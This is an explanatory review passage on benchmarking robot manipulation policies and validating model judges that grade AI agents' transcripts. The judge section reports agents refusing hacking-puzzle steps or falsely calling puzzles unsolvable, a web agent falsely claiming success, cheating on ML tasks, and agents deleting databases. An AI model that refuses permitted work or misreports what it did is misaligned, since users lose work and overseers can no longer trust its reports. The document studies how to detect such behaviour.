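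| Objects moved or added | 77.1% | 34.3% | 70.4% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 25.3% | 79.4% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 71.8% | 61.0% |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose lowered success rates the most, from about 95% to below 30% for some policies. Some of the camera changes double its distance or rotate it around the scene by tens of degrees, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the arm. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one had a success rate of only 16.8% after a change of viewpoint.

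Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 25 points on average, less than most other changes did. This may be because the policies ignore the instruction, rather than because they understand paraphrases. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its score hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell sharply only on the Long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

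Fei and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that almost all the policies ignore language. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, found that a blank instruction cut π0's score over all four groups from 94.15% to 25.2%, and π0.5's from 95.15% to 50.05%. Some loss is expected because the Goal tasks share a single scene, so the pictures alone can't show which task the user wants.

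But a policy can depend on the instruction without understanding it, by treating it as a label for a stored routine. *ManipScope* reports results on the Object tasks that fit this explanation. Two policies went to the requested object in 99 to 100% of runs when it was in one of the two places where the training targets had been. When it was anywhere else, one policy went to it in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none.

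### Why training allows this

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the demonstrations. Each one contains many pictures and movements but only one instruction, which can usually be guessed from the scene. If the picture shows a drawer, the task is probably to open or close it.

They make the argument precise with conditional entropy. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Then:

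H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps to predict the demonstrated action. It can't exceed the right side, which measures how uncertain the instruction is once the camera image is known. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy that uses only the cameras can imitate the demonstrations as well as one that also uses the instruction. If two instructions were equally common in every scene, the right side would be one bit, and ignoring the instruction could make a policy much worse at imitating the demonstrations.

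This shows that the shortcut is available, but a policy may still learn to use the instruction. *ManipScope* tested policies trained on another simulator's demonstrations, in which the instruction is never needed to tell one block from another. One of them, LingBot-VA, still picked the requested colour every time in a scene with three blocks, but most of the others did not.

### Which object the robot chose

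*ManipScope* records the first object that the robot moves at least 5 cm, to distinguish choosing the wrong object from mishandling the right one. In ten scenes, the researchers started the robot several times from exactly the same state and changed only the object named in the instruction. A policy that follows instructions should choose a different object each time.

Ten robot policies together followed every instruction on only 3.9% of 1,000 starting states, and on 68% they moved the same object whatever the instruction. Choosing objects at random would succeed on 16% of starting states over the ten scenes. It would get both instructions right a quarter of the time with two objects, and all three right one time in 27 with three objects. An agent built on GPT-6 followed every instruction on 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear enough and the tasks possible.

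A policy's success rate in these scenes therefore depended heavily on whether the requested object was the one it tended to choose. The policies tended to choose the smaller of two blocks, and success averaged 77.0% in the scene where that block was requested. They also tended to choose a block beside a plate over one on it, and success averaged 1.2% in the scene where the block on the plate was requested.

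The researchers then tested whether the policies lacked the necessary skills or were confused by the new scenes. Nine of the ten policies could usually complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks, and the problem also appeared in the original training scenes. When asked for the blue block in those scenes, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs. They tended to move the red block, which always comes first in the demonstrations. When a separate agent chose the target and left the movement to one of the policies, that policy followed every instruction on 7, 6 and 3 of ten states in each of three scenes, up from none.

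These checks suggest that the policies failed mainly because they chose the wrong object, though they can't establish whether a policy ignored the instruction or failed to recognise the object. In 50 of a separate set of 315 attempts by policies and agents, the robot touched the right object first but still did not finish the task.

### Newer policies

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a lot, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its policy, 2.1 points above π0.5, though changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements still cause trouble. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% over all 10,030 variants with no extra training for them. According to *CaPtain* (2026), most policies that score 94 to 99% on LIBERO keep 20 to 87% of that score on LIBERO-Plus. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that scored 97.0% on LIBERO and 55.3% on a sample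 of LIBERO-Plus. Their best version of a different design scored 81.1% on the same sample.

Most of LIBERO-Plus changes what the robot sees but not the task. Swapping the objects' positions requires a different motion, and π0.5 still does badly when they are swapped. Two new systems do much better. Singh and Kanjilal trained a small policy called RageVLA on demonstrations that they had rearranged in simulation, so that objects could be almost anywhere on the table. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model without demonstrations, by trial and error in simulation, with a reward for each completed task.

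| | Standard LIBERO | Swapped positions | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% | 0.75% as published, about 26% with the right instruction |
| RageVLA | 96% | 59% | 52% |
| Reasoning model | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Tang and colleagues took π0.5's scores from earlier work, including the doubtful 0.75%. With the corrected figure, the reasoning model still leads by about 31 points on new tasks, although it trails by 22.5 on the standard LIBERO test. Choosing between these systems by their LIBERO scores would therefore mean picking the one that copes worst when something moves.

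### What a failure says about the earlier successes

Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. But the robot did put the salad dressing in the basket, so its success was real, unlike that of the robot that passed with a computer mouse still in its gripper. In a factory where parts always arrive in the same place, a policy that repeats a learned motion may be the better choice. π0.5 passes more of the standard tasks than the reasoning model, which takes about four seconds to reason before each move, even on very fast hardware. However, the standard score doesn't show that the robot finds objects by looking for them or follows the instruction.

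A robot's failure after a change is only indirect evidence of how it succeeded before. A policy that looks for the object may still fail because the new picture is unlike anything in its training, or because the test is impossible or wrongly graded, as some of LIBERO-PRO's tests were. *ManipScope*'s checks on skills and training scenes rule out several of these explanations.

Changing one input in the original scene gives more direct evidence. RageVLA receives a list of objects and their positions along with the camera images. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions on the list and changed nothing else, success on the Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Nothing on the table had moved, so a stored motion would still have worked. The policy must therefore have been using the listed positions. Luo and Peng got the same kind of evidence about question-answering agents by planting wrong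 answers.

A policy can also succeed after a change by ignoring it, if the correct motion stays the same. Only a change that requires different behaviour can reveal this, so asking for the tomato sauce was a more informative test than paraphrasing the request for soup.

Training on varied scenes also helps a policy handle such changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the viewpoint changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot's starting pose changed. RageVLA was trained with objects in different positions, but never with different colours or textures. It succeeded 45% of the time on the Long tasks with restyled objects, compared with 92% for π0.5. Buyers should therefore test a robot under the changes likely where it will work, instead of relying on one overall robustness score.

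Nearly all this evidence comes from simulation, but Tang and colleagues also ran their model on a real two-armed robot after further training in simulation. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. They didn't run π0.5 on the same robot, so the trials can't show whether scores on changed tasks predict real performance better than standard scores do. Passing these tests also doesn't depend on how smoothly or safely the arm moved.

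## Measuring how a robot moves as well as whether it succeeds

Rearranging the objects tests whether a robot can still finish a task, but a robot can finish and still hit the table on the way, or move so jerkily that people would not want to work beside it. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated benchmark built to measure such differences. It has eight tasks for two-armed robots, including lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve, and about 3,000 demonstrations from people who controlled the arms in virtual reality.

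The benchmark records success and 13 other measures. One is stage progress, the share of the task's stages that the robot completed. The others cover how long the attempt took (in seconds and in control steps), how far the arms travelled, how jerkily they moved, how often they hit each other or their surroundings, how often an object slipped from the gripper, and how much the two arms differed in height and speed.

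Path length adds up the distance the gripper covers from each time step to the next. If x(t) is its position at step t and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector:

path length = the sum over t of ‖x(t+1) − x(t)‖

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel when a driver suddenly hits the brakes. The benchmark estimates it from four successive positions, Δt seconds apart, and averages the result over the attempt:

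jerk = the mean over t of ‖x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t)‖ / Δt³

A gripper that speeds up steadily along a line might pass through 0, 1, 4 and 9 cm, which gives 9 − 3×4 + 3×1 − 0 = 0. If the last position is 10 cm instead, the result is 1 cm, or a jerk of 10 m/s³ when the positions are recorded a tenth of a second apart.

### Two policies that pack a box

Wang and colleagues tested six policies, including π0.5 and ACT, a policy they trained separately for each task. On the box-packing task, π0.5 and ACT had similar success rates but moved very differently.

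| | Success rate | Jerk | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 m/s³ | 4.6 m | 3.7 s |
| ACT | 48% | 6.8 m/s³ | 1.7 m | 3.4 s |
| People (successful attempts only) | 100% | 28.2 m/s³ | 1.3 m | 0.7 s |

The two success rates have 95% intervals of about 14 points either way, so they overlap almost completely. The two intervals for jerk are far apart, and so are the two for path length.

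Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. But a policy picked at random from the six would come first in about 17, so success rate is still some guide to the other measures. Many of those measures also overlap. The three path lengths are almost perfectly correlated, as are the two measures of jerk. ACT did best on almost all of these five measures in every task but had the highest success rate in only one task, which explains about half of the 70 comparisons that the most successful policies lost.

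### Whether low jerk means good motion

A robot that never moved would have a perfect score on nine of the 13 measures: the path lengths, jerk, collisions, slips and the difference in speed between its arms. It would do badly only on progress and time, and possibly on the difference in height. In tests on a task in which one arm hands a cube to the other, the policy GR00T never succeeded and made almost no progress. Yet it had no slips, the fewest of the six policies, because it hardly ever picked the cube up.

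Failed attempts therefore matter, and the averages include them, since Wang and colleagues give jerk and path lengths for policies that never succeeded. About half of the box-packing attempts by π0.5 and ACT failed. The averages above could arise even if both policies moved equally far whenever they succeeded, as in this invented split:

| | Path when successful | Path when failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
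| π0.5 (54% successful) | 2.4 m | 7.2 m | 4.6 m |
| ACT (48% successful) | 2.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |

The 7.2 m is realistic because it is the average for another policy that failed 96% of its attempts at this task. In this split, π0.5 flails when it fails, while ACT stops early. That difference matters to someone standing nearby, but it doesn't mean ACT is more efficient when it succeeds. Separate averages for successes and failures would show whether it is.

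ACT also had lower jerk than the human operators on all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in how a learned policy generates movements rather than to better control, because people working by remote control make many small corrections. Speed probably contributes too, since making the same movement five times more slowly divides its jerk by 125. ACT took about five times as long as people to pack the box, but its jerk was only about four times lower.

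Researchers who study human movement met this problem earlier. *Motion Smoothness Metrics for Cannulation Skill Assessment* notes that raw jerk depends heavily on how long a movement lasts and how far it goes. The usual correction removes both:

dimensionless jerk = total squared jerk × duration⁵ / distance²

Dividing by the distance also stops a nearly motionless arm from scoring well automatically. *StairVLA* (2026), a paper on a robot policy, reports the logarithm of this measure for a real robot, along with the share of time the gripper is almost still. Together, the two measures can distinguish smooth movement from hesitation.

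Other corrections can still give misleading results. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports that several measures showed patients' movements becoming smoother as they recovered from a stroke, but one based on jerk showed the opposite. A hospital that used that measure to judge recovery would have concluded that its recovering patients were getting worse.

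Jerk may come from the controller rather than the policy. A policy sends target positions a few times a second, and a separate controller turns them into continuous motion. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) replayed the same commands through different controllers in simulation. The commands came from the hand movements of 20 people, with an average delay of 200 milliseconds.

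| Controller | Jerk | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to each new target | 615 m/s³ | 9.9 cm |
| Moves steadily between targets | 106 m/s³ | 11.9 cm |
| Also limits jerk directly | 23.5 m/s³ | 14.8 cm |

Changing the controller cut jerk by 83% or more, but the arm followed its commands less closely, which could spoil a task that needs precision. On a real arm, moving steadily between targets lowered jerk by only 3 to 14%, in six pairs of runs with an uncalibrated sensor. Ogunwoye and colleagues did not measure comfort or safety, so even the larger reduction may not matter to the people nearby.

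Collisions seem closer to what a robot's owner cares about. GR00T succeeded in 4% of block-stacking attempts and a policy called Diffusion Policy in 6%, but GR00T's arms hit each other 23.6 times per attempt, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy. On a real robot, that could mean repairs. But *RoboEval* counts contacts without measuring their force. Contact is also not always a fault, since people who turned the valve successfully averaged 6.4 collisions with their surroundings.

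### How well success separates policies

Wang and colleagues also compared how widely each measure varied across the six policies, by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. Success rate varied most, ahead of stage progress and the number of times a robot's arms hit each other. This variation is useful because it clearly separates π0.5 and ACT, which can often pack a box, from the other four policies, which seldom can. π0.5's path length, however, is close to that of GR00T, which never packed one.

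The method exaggerates this advantage, though, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the mean is small because most of the policies rarely succeeded. For box packing, the success rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 22 points, a ratio of about 1.1. The same results expressed as failure rates average 80% with the same standard deviation, so the ratio falls to about 0.3. The ratio also ignores measurement error, so it can't show whether two particular policies really differ.

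### Credit for completed stages

Stage progress, the share of a task's stages that a robot completes, is a natural supplement to the success rate when most attempts fail. Three policies that never succeeded at lifting a tray still completed 35 to 47% of the stages on average. When packing a box, GR00T made no measurable progress in 66% of its attempts, while ACT's failures were spread over several later stages, so a developer would need to fix different things in each policy.

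The benchmark's designers decide what the stages are, and those stages may reward one route through the task. *RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem on tasks that test a robot's memory. In one, the robot makes two cups of coffee, sweetens either one, and later has to pick out the sweetened cup. The grader records which cup the robot sweetened and checks the later choice against it. The score is the average success rate over the stages, so an easy early stage counts as much as a hard final one.

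A partial score can also give credit for work the robot didn't do. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on moving parts to and from conveyor belts. None completed a task in 360 attempts, but they scored between 11.2% and 12.5% for parts in the right place. The untouched starting scene scored 12.3%, because some parts were already in place. Four of the five policies therefore scored slightly lower than a robot that did nothing would have. On a second score that counts only newly moved parts, π0.5 got 0.4% and the others got zero.

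### Grades from experts

People can judge the whole attempt instead. For *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 13,000 attempts on real robots, some controlled by people and others by learned policies. Ten experts watched videos of about 6,000 of them and graded each from 1 to 10 on success, smoothness, visible collisions and speed, without using information about which policy was in control. The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's grades and those of the other nine.

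Liu and colleagues then checked how well simpler scores reproduced the experts' ranking.

| Score | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Physical measures with weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| Physical measures with weights fitted to experts' rankings | 0.90 |

A yes-or-no score can't reach a correlation of 1 with the experts' grades, because it can't rank one success above another. With 37% failures, as in this collection, the maximum is about 0.84. Since the actual correlation is 0.53, the experts must have graded many failures above some of the successes.

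The 0.90 comes from attempts not used to fit the weights, so it shows that a formula can reproduce these experts' preferences. But the experts were instructed to consider the same qualities that the formula measures, which accounts for some of the agreement. The grades also depend on what is visible in a video. Liu and colleagues say that visible collisions are evidence of quality, not a certificate of safety, and they did not test whether low-graded attempts led to damaged parts or later breakdowns.

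### Learning what must be precise

A robot can move smoothly throughout a task and still make mistakes, such as pushing a peg against the edge of a hole before it goes in. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) propose a score called SPECTRA for how precisely a robot handles objects in relation to each other.

SPECTRA learns what matters from 30 successful demonstrations per task, which a scripted program performs in simulation. It divides each demonstration into stages, such as approaching and grasping, and compares the objects' relative positions and angles at the same point in every demonstration. Where these vary by less than 4 mm, SPECTRA treats that direction of movement as constrained. The peg's alignment with the hole is constrained during insertion, for example, but the direction that a stacked cube faces is not. The usual variation between demonstrations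 sets a tolerance, and a new attempt incurs a cost only when it exceeds that tolerance. If c is the average cost over the attempt:

Q = exp(−c/2) if the objects end in the right positions, and 0 otherwise

An average cost of 0.2 gives a score of 0.90, and an average cost of 1 gives 0.61.

To test the score, Genua and colleagues had 15 people rate 105 simulated attempts by three policies on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which policy made each attempt. They compared the ratings with SPECTRA and four other measures. One was Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model used as a judge. Another was a learned progress score from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which uses a model to estimate from video how far the task has advanced, and so detects when a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers. Researchers originally developed such models to reward robots during training.

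| | Rank correlation with people, all 105 attempts | The 81 successes only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Learned progress score | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path | not compared | 0.42 |
| Lower jerk | not compared | 0.33 |

The figures for successes are more useful, because a score can match people's judgements over all attempts just by separating failures from successes. The progress score did poorly on successes, probably because pressing a peg against the wrong spot hardly delays the task. On peg insertion, people tended to prefer the longer and jerkier successes, in which the robot had aligned the peg more carefully, although there were only nine of them. On drawer closing, which needs little precision, jerk matched people's judgements better than SPECTRA did (0.54 against 0.22).

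ACT again had the shortest path and the lowest jerk, but the lowest SPECTRA score of the three policies. That ranking is uncertain because the averages include failed attempts, and Genua and colleagues chose the attempts to get a mix of successes and failures.

Whoever scripts the demonstrations in SPECTRA decides what counts as good execution. Genua and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would lose points for using a valid method missing from the demonstrations. AgentLens's reference graphs for coding agents have the same weakness. SPECTRA's score applies only to rigid objects and needs accurate measurements of where they are.

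The measure was also tested on a real robot arm. Carefully planned motions scored 0.95 and 0.93 on two tasks, close to the 0.99 typical of clean attempts in simulation. Attempts in which a person controlled the arm averaged only 0.61 and 0.62, although all 360 had looked successful. Thirteen of these scored zero because the object had ended up slightly out of position.

The best evidence that the score predicts anything beyond human opinion comes from a small experiment with these recordings. For each task, Genua and colleagues trained one policy on the 100 highest-scoring recordings and another on 100 chosen at random. Over the two tasks, the policies trained on high-scoring recordings succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and the others in 11 of 20. Luck in the attempts would seldom produce a gap this large by itself, but each policy was trained only once, so luck in training could also have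 contributed. Genua and colleagues tested which recordings make good training data, and did not examine damage or wear.

### How many trials it takes

Physical tests are slow, so robotics papers often report very few. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on real robots and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests comparing two policies. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50% extends about 30 points either way with 10 trials. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials per task to reduce this to 10 points.

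Comparing two policies takes more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each policy. By the same method, confirming the 6-point gap in success rate between π0.5 and ACT in box packing would take about 1,100 trials of each. Their difference in jerk was clear from a small fraction of that number. But a precise measurement can still measure the wrong thing, as the ratings of Upworthy's headlines did.

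Comparing two policies is more efficient when both start from the same arrangement of objects, because only trials in which one succeeds and the other fails help to tell them apart. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a 20-point difference requires 57 matched pairs.

Partial credit can reduce the number further. The method that Snyder and colleagues propose keeps a running total of the evidence that a new policy is better. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the researcher multiplies it by

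1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where the scores run from 0 to 1. The weight ξ is also between 0 and 1, and the researcher must set it before seeing the result of that pair. If the total reaches 20, the test stops and declares the new policy better. When the new policy is in fact no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. With a weight of 0.5 and a lead of 0.75 every time, the total would pass 20 after ten pairs.

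Snyder and colleagues applied this to existing results from five tasks on real robots, with up to 50 trials of each policy per task. With partial credit, their method reached a decision on four tasks using 286 trials in total, while the best method for yes-or-no scores reached a decision on only two and used 376. Their method compares policies by average progress, so a policy could win by getting further through tasks it never finishes.

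Even many trials measure only one trained copy of a policy, and a second copy trained the same way on the same data might have a different success rate. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 50 real trials per task for each policy and condition, and states that these may still have missed small effects. Its confidence intervals cover variation between trials but not between training runs, because training each policy many times would have been too expensive.

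## Model judges that grade whole transcripts

People can grade a robot from a short video, but reading an agent's transcript takes much longer. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours to read one attempt at a SWE-bench task. At that rate, one person would need about 140 years of full-time work to read the 143,209 coding attempts that Badertdinov and Golubev analysed. A program can count steps or find error messages in seconds, but it can't recognise a misstated refund policy, because an agent could word the mistake in many ways. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, as Cao and colleagues did for τ-bench.

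### Building a judge

A model judge gets a question, a rubric (written rules for answering the question) and a transcript. It returns a label, such as "policy broken", usually with an explanation. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for getting labels that people can trust:

1. Decide what the labels are for. They might help to show whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will carry over to ordinary use, or whether the agent does anything dangerous.
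2. Make sure the log contains what the judge needs. A judge can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing the agent's instructions.
3. Refine the rubric on example transcripts, then compare the judge's labels with people's labels on transcripts that played no part in the refinement.
4. Relate the labels to outcomes, starting with how common the behaviour is among passes and among failures. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed attempts, it hasn't raised the score much.

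*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice as a sequence of steps, with a worked example. The researchers' models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

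They then had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The judge read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking puzzle instead of grading the attempt, so they clarified the prompt.

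To validate the judge, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. Two measures matter in such a comparison. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the judge finds. A common summary combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge's F1 for detecting refusals was 0.998, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next.)

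Those figures don't quite describe the final judge. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the revised judge against the same validation set, which was therefore no longer unseen. The new definition also doesn't require the agent's claim to be false, so an agent that correctly said a puzzle was unsolvable could count as having refused.

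### How often judges are right

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but it can be much harder to judge whether an agent has completed a task. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) found this for agents that use websites. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four models on shopping sites, forums and business software. Where a second expert also labelled an attempt, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge marked as successes were failures.

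The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision but missed 44% of the real successes. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

On the WebArena benchmark, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Qwen2.5-VL instead came out ahead by about 4 points under the rules and by about 3 under a GPT-4o judge. Replacing the rules with this judge would have raised both scores but still ranked the two models in the wrong order.

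*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones. Two to four people labelled each attempt and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to get 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

| Judge of whether the agent succeeded | Precision | Recall |
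|---|---|---|
| Web: GPT-4o, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Web: the benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Phone: Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate judge | 87.6% | 96.3% |
| Phone: GPT-5-mini with a strict method | 90.5% | 61.9% |
| Phone: Qwen2.5-VL with a lenient method | 73.3% | 98.2% |

Humans labelled 53% of the phone attempts as successful. The figures in the table imply that, on the same attempts, the strict judge would report a success rate of about 36% and the lenient one about 71%. Changing the judge moved some agents by as many as 13 places in the ranking. More elaborate methods were not reliably better than showing the model a series of screenshots and asking whether the agent had succeeded.

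Judges are less reliable when they have to explain what went wrong. Pisupati and colleagues had three judges criticise individual steps in customer service attempts from τ-bench and in data-analysis attempts, and experienced data scientists checked the criticisms. About 88% of the best judge's criticisms picked out a step that contained an error, but only about 65% also gave the right reason. A developer who relied on its explanations would often look for the wrong fault. The checkers read only attempts in which a judge had flagged something, so the study measures precision and can't show how many errors the judges missed.

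Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers treat difficult cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and people, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests for cheating in machine-learning tasks, deliberately had people label mostly hard cases. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other in 23 cases but were wrong in 5 of those, so agreement between models does not replace a check by people.

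### Where judges go wrong

**Missing context.** In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge couldn't see the page, so it accepted the agent's claim. In the phone study, judges built on GPT-5-mini often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and gave failing grades to attempts in which the agent had finished the task earlier.

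Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 screenshots but only 86.6% with 192 smaller ones, at about the same cost.

A validation study can hide this problem. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) followed good practice by having three experts label 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, but the experts had the same information as the judge. This fairly tests how well the judge reads a transcript. If the log omits something important, though, the experts and the judge may make the same mistake and agree perfectly.

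A model judge can accept an agent's false account of its own work. One web agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the attempt. Dubois and colleagues advise requiring judges to cite the part of the transcript that supports each label. That would help here only if the judge had to cite the website's response instead of the agent's summary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit such weaknesses to mislead a judge.

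**Family preference.** *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compares four judges on conversations about customer complaints. Each judge most favoured agents from its own model family, though this preference was weakest in GPT-5. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents in Cao and colleagues' τ-bench work, so the same preference could have affected those results.

Simple precautions may not remove model judges' self-preference bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges follow a rubric, and that on two benchmarks it was stronger for longer outputs. Neither study tested agents' transcripts, which are usually longer than the outputs they did test.

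*Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses another possibility, that a judge prefers its own family's work because that work is better. Human labels help to distinguish this from favouritism, and they don't always show a bias towards the judge's own family. On WebArena, Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by only 8. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better on GPT-5.4 Mini's attempts than a judge from GPT-5.4 Mini's own family did. This is a reason to use an outside judge but not evidence of a large bias.

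The wording of a rubric can affect a judge's labels. On one of *BAITBENCH*'s subtler tasks, the two judges used different thresholds for telling a real result from noise, and their agreement (kappa) fell to 0.52, compared with 0.87 overall. A rubric that set the threshold might have prevented this. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that fuller definitions of cheating brought a judge's labels closer to people's. A rubric that works with one model may fail with another, so Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the judge again whenever the model changes.

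### When most of the flags are wrong

Even an accurate judge will raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a violation, and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 contain a violation and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 10% of the 950 clean runs, or 95. Only 45 of the 140 flagged runs, or 32%, contain a violation.

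The same judge does much better when violations are common:

| Share of runs with a violation | Real violations flagged per 1,000 runs | Clean runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Researchers often validate a judge on roughly equal numbers of violations and clean runs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample, which is sensible because a random one might contain hardly any violations. But a precision of 90% on that sample could fall to 32% in use if only 5% of runs contain a violation. To keep a precision of 90% at that rate, this judge would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better than precision, provided that the runs in the sample are typical of their kind.

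Differences in how often agents succeed also complicate comparisons between studies. Lù and colleagues' judging method, running on Qwen2.5-VL, had a precision of about 64% on web tasks but 80% when Wang and colleagues adapted it for phones, probably partly because successes were more common in the phone study. Better models therefore probably do not explain all of the rise in the best precision, from 69.8% in the web study to 92.3% in the phone study.

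Low precision may also mean that the judge is bad. When Lù and colleagues used a GPT-4o mini judge to flag attempts that had risked side effects, it caught 70.8% of them, but only 7.2% of its flags were right. The published percentages are consistent with 72 such attempts among the 1,106 in the test set, or 6.5%. That would mean the judge flagged about 700 attempts, and flagging attempts at random would have been nearly as precise.

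### Finding an incident and estimating a rate

A precision of 32% can be acceptable, depending on what the labels are for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete a database. People can easily check each flagged run, and a few confirmed deletions may be enough evidence for a company to act. For this purpose, missing few deletions matters more than avoiding false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, people would read only the 140 flagged runs and find 45 of the 50 violations.

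The five missed violations are scattered among 860 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 100 of those runs would contain none of the five more than half the time. A clean sample therefore doesn't show that the judge found every violation. Researchers looking for a very rare event may do better to run a second, broader search, such as flagging every run in which the agent used the internet, and then read the flagged runs more closely.

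Estimating how often violations occur requires a different standard, because false alarms inflate the estimate as well as taking time to read. The judge flags 14% of runs, although the true rate is 5%. If another agent breaks rules in 10% of its runs, the judge will flag 18%, so an agent that breaks rules twice as often will be flagged at a rate less than a third higher.

The correction for a grader's errors, introduced earlier for success rates, recovers the true figure: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05. But this works only if the team knows the specificity accurately. If it is really 87%, the judge will flag 16.85% of runs, and a team that still assumes 90% will calculate a violation rate of about 8.6%. Even after labelling 400 clean runs by hand, the team would know the specificity only to within about 3 points either way. A team comparing two agents also needs to measure the judge's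 accuracy on each, since a difference in accuracy can reverse the result.

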